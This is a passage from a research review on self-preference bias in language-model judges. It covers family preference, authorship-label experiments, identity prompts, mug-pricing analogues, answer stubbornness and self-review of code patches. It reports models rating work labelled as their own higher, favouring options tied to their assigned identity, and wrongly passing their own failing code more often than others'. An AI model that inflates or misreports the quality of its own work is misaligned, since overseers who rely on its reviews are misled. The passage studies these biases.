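In Pombal and colleagues' coding results, nine of the judges were 1.88 times as likely to pass their own failing code as other developers' when they recognised it as theirs, but only 0.72 times as likely when they didn't. Recognition could have caused the leniency, or the judges could have both claimed and passed the code because it looked right to them.

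### Siblings and harsh self-critics

Koyama and colleagues also tested whether models favour related models, as familiarity predicts. They had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions. After adjusting for how harshly each judge scored, they compared the scores that different judges gave the same model. All 12 favoured their own captions, and models built on Qwen tended to favour one another. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which had inherited parts of its training process. It came out before they did, so it can't have learned that they were related to it.

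Family preference is not universal, though. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. The preference can also be small. When *Feedback Forensics* (2025) replaced a Gemini judge of personality traits with a Claude one, the Claude models' trait scores rose by 0.016 and the Gemini models' fell by 0.025, relative to the GPT models'. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compared ordinary models, which write token by token, with diffusion models, which refine a whole passage. Two of the six judges marked down text from models of their own type.

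Some models underrate their own work too. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B scored its own summaries lower than other judges did, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own higher. The direction of the bias can also change with the task. Pombal and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed its own programs on 78% of failed tests, compared with 58% for programs by other developers' models. On medical advice, where a panel of models decided what was correct, it wrongly credited its own answers 17% of the time and others' 24%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own programs on 30% of failed tests, compared with 17% for programs by other developers' models, but showed no clear bias on medical advice.

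A fixed attachment to its own work should bias a judge in the same direction on every task, unless a stronger influence counteracts it. So should a preference for predictable text, since a model's own medical advice is presumably as familiar to it as its own code. Shared errors fit the differences between tasks better. A misunderstanding in a program can keep its author from noticing a bug, whereas a model may leave out when to call an ambulance even though it has learned that medical advice should include this.

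### What would separate familiarity from ownership

A preference for siblings' work is evidence for familiarity, but it isn't conclusive, because a judge might mistake a sibling's text for its own. A false label is a stronger test. Suppose a judge prefers its own summary and is then told that another model wrote it. If it still prefers that summary, a belief about authorship can't be the whole cause, provided the judge accepts the label. If it now prefers whichever summary is labelled as its own, familiarity can't be the whole cause, because the words haven't changed. Chae and colleagues make this argument about their label experiment, in which the judged selections stayed identical.

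Panickssery and colleagues tried both correct and swapped labels. On one set of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preference and chose the summary falsely labelled as theirs. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other set, and it made none for Llama 2 on either set.

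## Ownership alone: the endowment effect and authorship labels

Economists and psychologists have spent decades studying whether people think better of something merely because they own it. They have mostly used coffee mugs.

### The mug experiments

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave a university mug, worth $6 at the campus bookstore, to every other student in a class of 44. After everyone had examined their own mug or a neighbour's, the owners marked whether they would sell at each price on a list, and the others marked whether they would buy. Because chance decided who got a mug, about half of the 22 owners should have valued theirs less than a potential buyer did, and about 11 mugs should have changed hands. Between one and four changed hands in each of four rounds of trading. The median owner wanted $5.25,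 while the median buyer would pay $2.25 in most rounds.

The same students had just traded tokens that they could cash in for a stated sum. The researchers expected 33 trades over three rounds and got 33, so the students understood the procedure and weren't asking high prices out of habit. The gap appeared only with goods whose value the students had to judge for themselves. Kahneman and colleagues think this ambiguity is necessary for the effect, though not sufficient.

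Buyers might offer less because they have to spend their own money. To check this, the researchers added a group of "choosers" in an experiment with 77 students. Choosers owned no mug and paid nothing, but picked either a mug or cash at each price. Sellers faced the same choice, since they too would go home with a mug or money. Yet the median seller valued the mug at $7.12, compared with $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers, so reluctance to spend could explain only a small part of the gap between buyers and sellers.

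Kahneman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Knetsch that resembles a pairwise comparison. When students could choose between a mug and a bar of Swiss chocolate, 56% took the mug. Of the students who instead started with a mug and could swap it for chocolate, 89% kept it. Of the students who started with the chocolate, only 10% swapped it for a mug.

The proposed explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. An owner treats giving up the mug as a loss, while a chooser treats getting one as a gain. Sentimental attachment can't be the reason, because the effect appeared as soon as people received the mug.

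In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) suspected that the gap came from confusion about the experiments. In a common method for finding out what something is worth to a person, the experimenter asks for a price and then draws another at random, and any trade takes place at the drawn price. Participants can't influence that price, so they do best by answering honestly, but only those who understand the method will see this. Plott and Zeiler combined the precautions used in earlier studies, including extensive training and paid practice, and found no gap for mugs. Replying to critics in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, Plott and Zeiler (2010) wrote that such procedures could make the gap appear and disappear.

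The critics, Isoni, Loomes and Sugden, reassessed the 2005 experiment. They also found no gap for mugs, but found a persistent one for lotteries under the same procedures. Plott and Zeiler replied that their own lottery rounds were the practice, so people had made those choices before they were trained. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) then tried and failed to replicate the original result in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*. It remains unclear how much of the effect survives careful procedures. But the dispute shows that a gap between selling and buying prices may come from how the experimenter asks for them, which also matters for tests on models.

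### Ownership without loss

Loss aversion gives little reason to expect a model to overrate its own draft, because scoring a draft doesn't mean giving it up. An effect of ownership itself would be more relevant.

Morewedge and colleagues (2009), in *Bad riddance or good rubbish*, separated the effect of ownership from that of loss aversion. Buyers who already owned an identical mug offered as much for a second one as sellers demanded, although only the sellers stood to lose a mug. In another experiment, brokers traded mugs on behalf of other people and so had nothing to lose. The buyers' and sellers' brokers agreed on a price, but both traded at higher prices if they owned the same kind of mug. Morewedge and colleagues concluded that ownership, not loss aversion, causes the endowment effect. Giblin (2020), in *Ownership Polarization*, similarly writes that merely owning a good makes people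 rate it higher, even when there is no threat of losing it.

The closest human precedent for an authorship label is *The SPOT effect* (Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides, 2017), which tested ownership of a theory rather than of goods. Participants learned about two imaginary alien species and a theory about which one preyed on the other. They then saw several pieces of evidence and, after each, judged how likely the theory was to be true. Those who had read that the theory was theirs, although they had done nothing to produce it, thought it more likely to be true than those who had read that it belonged to someone called Alex or had read of no owner.

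If people rate "your theory" above "Alex's theory", they may be favouring their own or distrusting Alex's. Only a comparison with the same theory presented without an owner can separate these explanations.

If ownership alone biases a model, telling it "this is yours", whether or not that is true, should make it score a piece of work higher than it scores the same work with no label. The token experiment suggests that the label should matter less when the model can assess the work's quality directly.

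### What a model charges for a mug

Several researchers have tried close versions of the mug experiment on models. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 human biases, using made-up management decisions and a scale from −1 to 1 on which 0 means no bias. The endowment effect ranked near the bottom, and GPT-4o scored only 0.06 for it. The same model scored 0.62 for loss aversion, which is thought to cause the endowment effect in people. The models also tended to prefer change to the status quo, the opposite of what one would expect from an owner reluctant to give up a mug.

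Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, stayed closer to the original. They gave small open models descriptions of ordinary objects, such as a plain white 11-ounce mug, a notebook or a travel umbrella. They told the model either that it had just received the item, and asked for the minimum price it would accept, or that it did not own the item, and asked for the maximum it would pay. Qwen3-4B, reasoning before it answered, would sell for an average of $5.17 and buy for $7.89. All the models they tested put a lower price on an object when they owned it, the reverse of the endowment effect.

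The model may have interpreted a seller as someone who wants to get rid of the item. When Tak and colleagues tried a prompt that said this explicitly, the average selling price fell to $3.84. When they instead described the item as an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy, the price was $4.13, still far below the buying price. They suggest that developers have trained models to be so helpful that the models default to fair prices instead of prices in their own favor.

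The models may simply have been responding to the wording of the prompts. One prompt asked for a minimum and the other for a maximum, with both words in capitals. Suppose a model thinks a mug costs between $5 and $8. It might give the bottom of that range when asked for a minimum and the top when asked for a maximum, without considering ownership. The prompts about unwanted items and gifts couldn't test this because they kept the word "minimum". Some of Kahneman and colleagues' students also had to name minimum selling prices and maximum buying prices, but the sellers still asked for more than the buyers offered, so the students' answers had a different cause from the models'.

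The reversed gap is little reason to think that models are modest about their work, and a normal gap probably wouldn't have been better evidence that they overrate it. In their pilot experiments, Kahneman and colleagues got a more consistent effect when people physically held the object than when they only had a right to receive it later. A model only gets one sentence about a mug that doesn't exist. It also didn't make the mug, and it can answer by recalling what mugs cost. In self-critique, a model judges how good something is, not what price it would accept for it. A model can also easily replace a draft, and Kahneman and colleagues don't expect owners to resist selling something if they can easily get a perfect substitute for less.

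### Ten judges and a label

Authorship labels test the prediction more directly. Their effect is hard to isolate with ordinary writing, because a judge may recognise or prefer its own style whatever the label says. Labels that name real models also introduce the effect of those models' reputations. In an earlier experiment that Chae and colleagues describe, the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. This made Claude look self-favouring and Gemini self-critical, though both results may reflect only Claude's good reputation with both models.

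Chae and colleagues avoided both problems. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a pool of 200 one-sentence story elements covering events, characters, settings and style. They had each model pick the 20 most useful elements for a single story, and repeat this 30 times. No model wrote a story. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria: originality, coherence, tellability (whether there is a point worth telling) and "dimensionality" (how much the elements depend on one another).

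Every selection drew on the same pool of sentences, so it couldn't reveal the chooser's writing style. But the models' tastes differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than the other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also scored its selections among the best. Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points lower than others', and the small Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 lower. After using a statistical model to adjust for each judge's harshness and the quality of each model's selections, Chae and colleagues still found an average self-preference of 0.18 points across all ten judges. It fell to zero when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral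 Large 3, which had given nearly everything the same score.

Two judges with almost no gap of their own could account for the whole effect. Like the coin-flipping judge described earlier, a judge that gives every selection about the same score will seem to overrate its own selections if the other judges think they are poor.

However, this zero is an average, and some judges may well favour their own taste while others dislike it. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them, its standard deviation was 0.41 points, more than twice the average effect.

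For the label experiment, the researchers found 40 pairs of selections for each judge. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had given the two nearly the same blind scores. The judge then scored each of these selections again, one at a time, three times with a sentence calling it "your own selection" and three times with a sentence attributing it to "another language model". The label was false for half of these 4,800 scores.

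| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The true author made practically no difference to the scores. The self-label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the other-label, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. The effect was 0.57 points for dimensionality, 0.53 for originality, 0.32 for tellability and 0.29 for coherence. Coherence may be easier to see than the other qualities, because a judge can partly check it by looking for contradictions between the elements. The smaller effect there fits the idea that labels matter more when quality is harder to see, but four criteria are too few to establish it.

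These results are less clear evidence of ownership bias when compared with the blind scores, because the labels affected the judges differently. Six judges raised their scores under the self-label and lowered them under the other-label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised their scores under the self-label but did not lower them under the other-label. GPT-5.5 kept its scores the same under the self-label but scored selections 0.34 points lower under the other-label. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels.

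Averaged over the ten judges, the self-label raised the blind score by about 0.15 points and the other-label lowered it by about 0.28, so roughly two-thirds of the effect came from marking down work attributed to another model. Only the remaining third came from rating work higher because it was labeled as the judge's own, which is the effect Gregg and colleagues' experiment would predict. This split is less certain than the total because any added sentence about where a selection came from might shift a judge's scores, as seems to have happened with Llama.

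A judge that chooses well could reasonably give higher scores to selections labelled as its own. This might justify Kimi's preference for the label, since its selections were among the best. But the same preference in Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B doesn't reflect an accurate view of their own choices. Both gave their own selections much lower scores than other models' when they couldn't see who had made them, yet both gave higher scores to anything labelled as their own. Qwen3.6-35B had the largest gap between the two labels, at 0.65 points.

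The phrase "another language model" may have negative associations of its own, since much of what people have written about language models is unflattering. A label such as "a colleague" or "an expert" might not have counted against a selection.

### Research proposals

Picking story elements is very different from the judging companies ask models to do, so Chae and colleagues repeated the label experiment with research proposals. Each of the ten models wrote nine proposals, three on each of three topics. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote all 90 in a uniform style. The judges scored them from 1 to 10 using a review form from an earlier study of AI-generated research ideas. The researchers then formed 85 pairs of proposals, one by the judge and one by another model, with blind overall scores no more than half a point apart.

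Again, the label affected scores, but the true author had no detectable effect. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own, rather than another model's, raised its overall score by 0.20 points, its novelty score by 0.24 and its excitement score by 0.21, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The change in expected effectiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

The effect on the overall score is about 2% of the scale's range, compared with 7% for the story elements. An effect this small is unlikely to make a bad proposal score well, but it could easily change which of two good ones scores higher. An agent that can test only a few of its ideas has to choose between good proposals in this way.

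Simple attachment should make a proposal look better in every respect, so it doesn't easily explain the feasibility result. The label may instead lead the judge to treat the proposal as a bolder one. Bold ideas are often hard to carry out, so a judge that rates its own proposal as more novel and exciting may also rate it as less practical. Or the judge may have learned the modest way people describe their own plans, as exciting but difficult. Chae and colleagues conclude only that the direction of the bias depends on the criterion.

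A test for self-favouring can therefore give opposite results depending on which criterion it uses. With the same judges and proposals, feasibility scores alone would have shown the judges being hard on themselves, and novelty scores alone would have shown them favouring themselves.

The judges in both experiments gave the same selection different scores under different labels, but neither experiment had an independent measure of quality to show which score was more accurate. Chae and colleagues point out that they don't know whether the effect would occur with tasks that have checkable answers. Khullar and colleagues found that labels alone had little effect in code review, which is one such task.

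### Telling a model who it is

Chae and colleagues used labels to tell a judge what it had made. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) instead told models who they were, then examined how the models treated anything connected with that identity. They ran 72 experiments on eight models.

Most of these experiments used a word-association task. The model receives a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and writes one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. A model with no preference should match its own name with pleasant words, and the rival's with unpleasant ones, about half the time. GPT-4o did so almost always on the public chat website, but the preference disappeared when it was tested through the programming interface that developers use.

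The difference seems to come from one line in the website's hidden instructions, where OpenAI apparently tells the model that it is ChatGPT. The programming interface doesn't supply that line, and without it GPT-4o accepted the premise when asked which version of Claude it was. So Lehr and colleagues added the line themselves, sometimes with the wrong name.

| Condition for GPT-4o | Favours GPT over Gemini | Favours GPT over Claude |
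|---|---|---|
| Public website | 98% | 90% |
| Programming interface, no identity given | 53% | 51% |
| Told that it is ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| Told that it is the rival model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash also followed the identity it was given, though less completely. When told it was GPT, it still favoured Gemini slightly, at 56%. The effect appeared even when the researchers told models they were Kingo, a made-up model they could have learned nothing about. Merely mentioning a name can't explain this, because telling GPT-4o "You are not ChatGPT" did not make it favour GPT.

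To test judgments of quality rather than word matching, Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to advise on realistic decisions: whether to hire a marketing manager who had praised one model and dismissed the other, whether to buy security software that ran on one of them, and how safe a medical chatbot was. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the model rated the option connected with its assigned identity significantly higher.

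For example, with the identity of ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a medical chatbot's safety at 4.77 out of 7 if the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini, a lead of 0.15 for GPT. With the identity of Gemini, it gave ratings of 4.57 and 5.12, a lead of 0.55 for Gemini. If the two identities shift the ratings by equal amounts, each shifted them by about 0.35 points, and GPT-4o separately favored the Gemini chatbot by about 0.20 points. An experiment that used only the true identity would have found just the 0.15 lead, less than half of the estimated effect.

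Lehr and colleagues argue that this is a real preference and not role-play. They told the models to be neutral and unbiased, which should have changed the role they were playing, but the effect hardly weakened. This isn't decisive, because a model told to be a neutral ChatGPT could still be playing ChatGPT. A version of the experiment with no assigned identity and no model names provides better evidence. Both models in that version paired words such as "me" and "myself" with pleasant words. That might explain why the phrase "your own" alone was enough to influence Chae and colleagues' judges.

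For self-critique, it matters little whether the preference is a role or something deeper, because the score changes either way. A more important limitation is that none of these experiments tested the model's own work. The models favoured a product that ran on "their" model or a person who had praised that model, which doesn't show that they would favour a patch or an essay they had written. The two models in the decision tests are also several generations old.

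In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported testing newer models for a similar bias, a tendency to favour themselves when making decisions. It later rebuilt the test with Bloom, its tool for generating behavioural tests automatically. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the models compared in both versions. More reasoning reduced the bias in the older Claude Sonnet 4 because the model more often identified a conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose more evenly. An agent that has to decide whether its own draft is finished cannot decline in this way.

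## Sticking with an answer already given

A model reviewing its work has usually already taken a position, by giving an answer or by picking one design over another. People tend to favor a position more once they have taken it. The psychologist Jack Brehm demonstrated this in 1956 with a procedure that became standard. People rate a set of items, such as posters or albums, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reviews decades of such studies, in which the rating of the chosen item typically rises and that of the rejected one falls. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they did conflicts with what they think. Someone who rejected a poster they liked can reduce that discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so good.

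Choosing an option can also change how people remember it. In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (2000), Mather, Shafir and Johnson found that people asked to recall which option had which features attributed more good features to the one they had chosen, sometimes wrongly. Believing that one chose an option may be enough to cause this. In *Memory attributions for choices* (2007), Henkel and Mather gave some participants a false reminder, similar to a false authorship label, that they had chosen an option they had actually rejected. These participants' memories favoured the option they believed they had chosen.

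### Do choices change preferences or reveal them?

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), pointed out that Brehm's procedure can produce its famous result even if choosing doesn't change anyone's preferences. Suppose Beth rates two ice creams 7 out of 10 each. Ratings are rough, so she probably likes one slightly more, and her choice is a clue to which. When she rates them again, she will probably rate the chosen one higher because she liked it more all along.

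They applied the same reasoning to an experiment with four-year-olds. Each child chose between two items they had rated equally, then between the rejected item and a third with the same rating. The children took the rejected item only 37% of the time, as if they had turned against it. But three items can be ranked in six ways, and if a child chooses A over B, only three of those rankings remain possible. In two of them, the third item, C, also ranks above B. A child whose preferences never changed should therefore pick B about a third of the time, not half.

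Chen and Risen then had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Half of the students chose between their seventh and ninth prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose afterwards. The chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one in the first group and 1.75 places in the second, whose choice still lay in the future. In a follow-up where students knew they would receive the print they chose, the gains were 1.94 and 0.94 places, a difference just short of statistical significance. (Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the procedure always creates a false gain. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), showed that the theorem is wrong in general, though it holds when the first ratings are identical. They still consider the procedure flawed.)

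One way around the problem is to stop preferences from guiding the choice. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told 21 people that they would choose between holiday destinations whose names flashed by too fast to read, but showed them only nonsense characters. The computer then displayed two destinations and marked the one the person had supposedly picked. Ratings of the marked destinations rose afterwards, but not in two other groups, who watched the computer choose for them.

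The effect seems to be real but smaller than psychologists once thought. Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that dealt with the objection and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of the older research. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, put it at 0.40 across 43 corrected studies. The effect may also depend on what people are choosing. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no effect in a large experiment with lotteries for real money. However, one lottery in each initial choice was obviously better, which left people with little to rationalise.

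### Hiding an answer from the model that gave it

Chen and Risen's objection applies to models as well. A model that repeats its answer when asked again may simply be drawing on the same knowledge both times. But experimenters can erase a model's only record of having answered, which they can't do with a person.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used this to separate the two explanations. In each trial, the model, usually Google's Gemma 3 12B, first answered a two-choice question about a city, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers measured its confidence from the probability it gave to each option's letter, rather than by asking how sure it was, and corrected these probabilities to roughly match how often it was right.

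The researchers then showed the model the exchange again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". A new message gave the answer and accuracy of a second model, which the researchers had invented. Its answer agreed with the first one, opposed it or was also replaced by "xx", and its stated accuracy ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. The model could then keep its answer or change it. The researchers tested Gemma on 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations of visibility, advice and accuracy.

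Whatever led Gemma to choose 25.3 the first time is still present the second time, so that initial preference should make it stick with 25.3 equally often whether or not its first answer is shown.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Without any advice, it never abandoned a visible answer but, judging from the averages, abandoned about 12% of hidden ones because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt. Most of the overall gap came from cases with opposing advice.

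Seeing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma got about 75% of these questions right. If its average initial confidence matched that accuracy, seeing its own answer raised its confidence to about 96%, although the answer added no new information.

Three other models showed the same bias. The second column shows how far the share of changed answers fell when the first answer was visible, averaged over all kinds of advice. The last two columns cover opposing advice only.

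| Model | Drop when visible | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o differed from the other models. Without advice, it changed 35.2% of hidden answers and only 0.7% of visible ones, but when the adviser disagreed, it changed visible answers almost as often as hidden ones.

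For GPT-4o, the masked version wasn't a neutral baseline. Its confidence fell by about 0.15 when it saw neither its answer nor any advice, and rose by about 0.14 when it could see its answer. So roughly half of the difference came from the drop in confidence in the masked version. Perhaps GPT-4o took the invitation to change a hidden answer as a hint that the answer was wrong. Gemma 3 12B's confidence hardly changed in the masked version, so its result doesn't have this problem.

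### Copying, or standing by its own answer?

A simpler explanation is that the model copies the answer it sees without rereading the question. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking which of two two-digit numbers was even, a question easy enough for the model to get right every time. In some trials, they replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own, so it must have been reading the question, at least when the answer was obvious. Gemma might still rely on whichever letter it is shown when it is unsure of a latitude.

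Text in the context might also outweigh facts that a model has to recall from training. Kumaran and colleagues therefore listed 400 invented cities with their latitudes in the prompt, to make the facts as available as the earlier answer. Gemma still changed only 17.2% of visible answers, compared with 33.2% of hidden ones. This gap is substantial, although the researchers describe it as similar to the original gap in one place and significantly smaller in another.

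The most direct evidence on ownership comes from a variant in which Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with Gemma changing 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. This resembles the human experiment, where ratings did not change if a computer had made the choice. The answer was apparently still in the model's own turn, so a sentence about who wrote it was enough to cancel the effect. In code review, however, Khullar and colleagues found that labels had little effect.

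Besides attributing the answer to another model, the new prompt included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own answer. Gemma may have ignored the other model's answer because of this warning. Ignoring it isn't obviously correct, since a model of similar size probably gets a similar share of these questions right, and its answer should count for something. Some of Gemma's apparent attachment to its own answer could therefore be neglect of the other model's. A cleaner test would state the same accuracy for both.

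### Too much weight on disagreement

Gemma was stubborn when left alone, but criticism moved it much further than it should have. Kumaran and colleagues measured this against Bayes' rule, which gives the confidence that an ideal reasoner would have after hearing the advice. If *c* is the initial confidence and *r* is the adviser's accuracy, then after opposing advice:

new confidence = *c*(1 − *r*) / [*c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*r*]

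Suppose a model is 80% confident in answer b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says the answer is a. Either b is right and the adviser is wrong, which has a probability of 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, or a is right and so is the adviser, which has a probability of 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. The model's confidence in b should fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, so it should be less sure but keep its answer. If the adviser had said b, the model's confidence should have risen to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or 90%.

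When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma 3 12B's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, averaged over all levels of accuracy. In the example, confidence would drop by 43 points instead of 17, to 37%, and the model would switch to the less likely answer. The ratio was 2.4 for GPT-4o and 3.4 for Gemma 3 27B. Agreeing advice moved Gemma 3 12B only 1.1 times as far as it should have. When the first answer was visible, opposing advice still moved the model twice as far as it should have, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer.

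Under Bayes' rule, a model choosing between two options should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. An adviser who is right half the time provides no information and should change nothing. Yet when such an adviser disagreed with Gemma's hidden initial answer, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 77%. This threshold rose to 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70% accuracy.

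Some of the contrast between opposing and agreeing advice arises because a confidence of 80% has much more room to fall than to rise. In the example, a model that treated the adviser as 87% accurate instead of 70% would fall to 37% after disagreement. After agreement, it would rise to about 97%, which is 1.6 times the proper rise. Gemma's figure was only 1.1, so the model probably did treat disagreement as more informative than agreement. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval makes models deferential, but they note that ordinary flattery should also exaggerate the effect of agreement.

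The two errors can partly cancel out. After opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence was 0.30 too low with its answer hidden, but only 0.09 too high with its answer visible. The larger Gemma's confidence was 0.34 too low with its answer hidden and almost exactly right with it visible. Hiding a model's earlier answer can therefore make its judgment worse if someone is about to criticise that answer.

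Models don't always back down when opposed. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models, and each debater privately rated its chances of winning after every round. Only one side can win, so if both ratings are high, at least one model is overconfident. However, the debaters had a side to defend and arguments to answer, while Gemma received only a verdict and an accuracy figure.

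### When an earlier answer is evidence

Sticking with an answer is not always a bias. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe a shopper who can't decide whether she likes a brand of shampoo, remembers buying it before and concludes that she must have had a good reason. She is often right, and goes wrong only if she has forgotten that she bought it because she was in a rush or because it was on offer.

A model can be in the shopper's position. GPT-4o changed more than a third of its hidden answers without any advice, so a single attempt from it is evidently noisy, and a record of an earlier attempt is useful. The case is stronger for o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. The second prompt included its answer but not its reasoning, so the answer was the only trace of that earlier work. Some of its 24.5-point drop may therefore have been sensible. Similarly, a coding agent's earlier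 choice of design is useful evidence if the agent ran tests before choosing and the results are no longer in its context. If the agent can still read the results, the choice adds little.

This defence doesn't justify Gemma's extra 21 points. Suppose Gemma is 75% confident and treats its first answer as advice from a separate adviser who is right 75% of the time. Bayes' rule would then raise its confidence to 90%, a gain of 15 points. But the first answer actually came from the same knowledge that Gemma uses the second time, so the gain should be even smaller.

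These measurements compare the model's final confidence with its own starting point. They show that seeing an answer made Gemma too sure of it, but not how often this led it to keep a wrong answer it would otherwise have corrected. The questions were also narrow. A statistical model that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to four-option factual questions did predict Gemma's behaviour on school maths problems, so the pattern isn't limited to questions about latitude, but choosing between two letters is very different from writing a page of prose or a research plan.

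All the models in the experiment date from 2024 or early 2025, so the size of either effect in current models is uncertain. The label effect that Chae and colleagues found in newer models doesn't settle this, because their judges saw no earlier verdict that they could defend.

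## Finding faults in one's own work

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, the model only had to keep an answer or change it. A reviewer has to search a page of code or a chain of reasoning for faults without knowing whether there are any. If people search their own work less carefully than other people's, they should find more faults in it when they think someone else wrote it.

### Arguments under another name

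Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this on 237 Americans recruited online. Participants solved five short logic problems, choosing one of five conclusions for each and explaining their choice in writing. They then saw the problems again one at a time, with their earlier answer beside a different answer and explanation from "another participant", and could change their answer.

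On the fourth problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and explanation as the other person's, and credited the participant with an answer they had never given. This was the right answer if the participant had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer if they had been right.

Afterwards, 53% said they had noticed the swap. Of the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones, so they were not just harsher on all arguments alike.

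A second experiment tested whether people did better only because they saw the problem twice. The 174 participants gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer as they wrote. Writing the argument hardly helped, since 17% dropped a wrong answer and 13% dropped a right one. After the swap, people who hadn't noticed it rejected 69% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

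However, the swap changed both the author's name and the answer people were told they had given, so they disagreed with the argument before they read it. Trouche and colleagues expected disagreement to make people read more critically, whoever the author was. Showing people their own argument under another name, without telling them they had given a different answer, would have isolated the effect of authorship.

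The swap also made improvement easy, because anyone who had been wrong was now shown the right answer as their own and only had to keep it. In the first experiment, the share of right answers among people who missed the swap rose from 41% to 62%. If they had kept the answer attributed to them 56% of the time, whether or not it was right, the share would still have risen to about 51%. So only about half of the gain required them to tell good arguments from bad.

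Another problem is that the people who noticed the swap had done better on the logic. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had been right noticed it, compared with 41% of those who had been wrong. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, an article about the study, suggests that some of the participants who didn't notice were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

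Researchers can run this experiment on a model without deception by showing it its own patch in a fresh context, and they have no suspicious participants to exclude. If the human result carries over, the model should find more faults in the fresh context than when the patch appears in its own turn, and the difference should be largest for bad work.

### One patch in three layouts

Khullar and colleagues found this pattern across ten models when they compared a fresh context with the two kinds of own-turn presentation. In one experiment they used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, and kept problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. Each model wrote a patch and rated its correctness out of ten. The projects' own tests showed whether the patch worked.

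They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Where the judge saw its own patch | AUROC |
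|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 |
| Same reply, straight after writing it | 0.89 |
| Earlier assistant turn | 0.92 |

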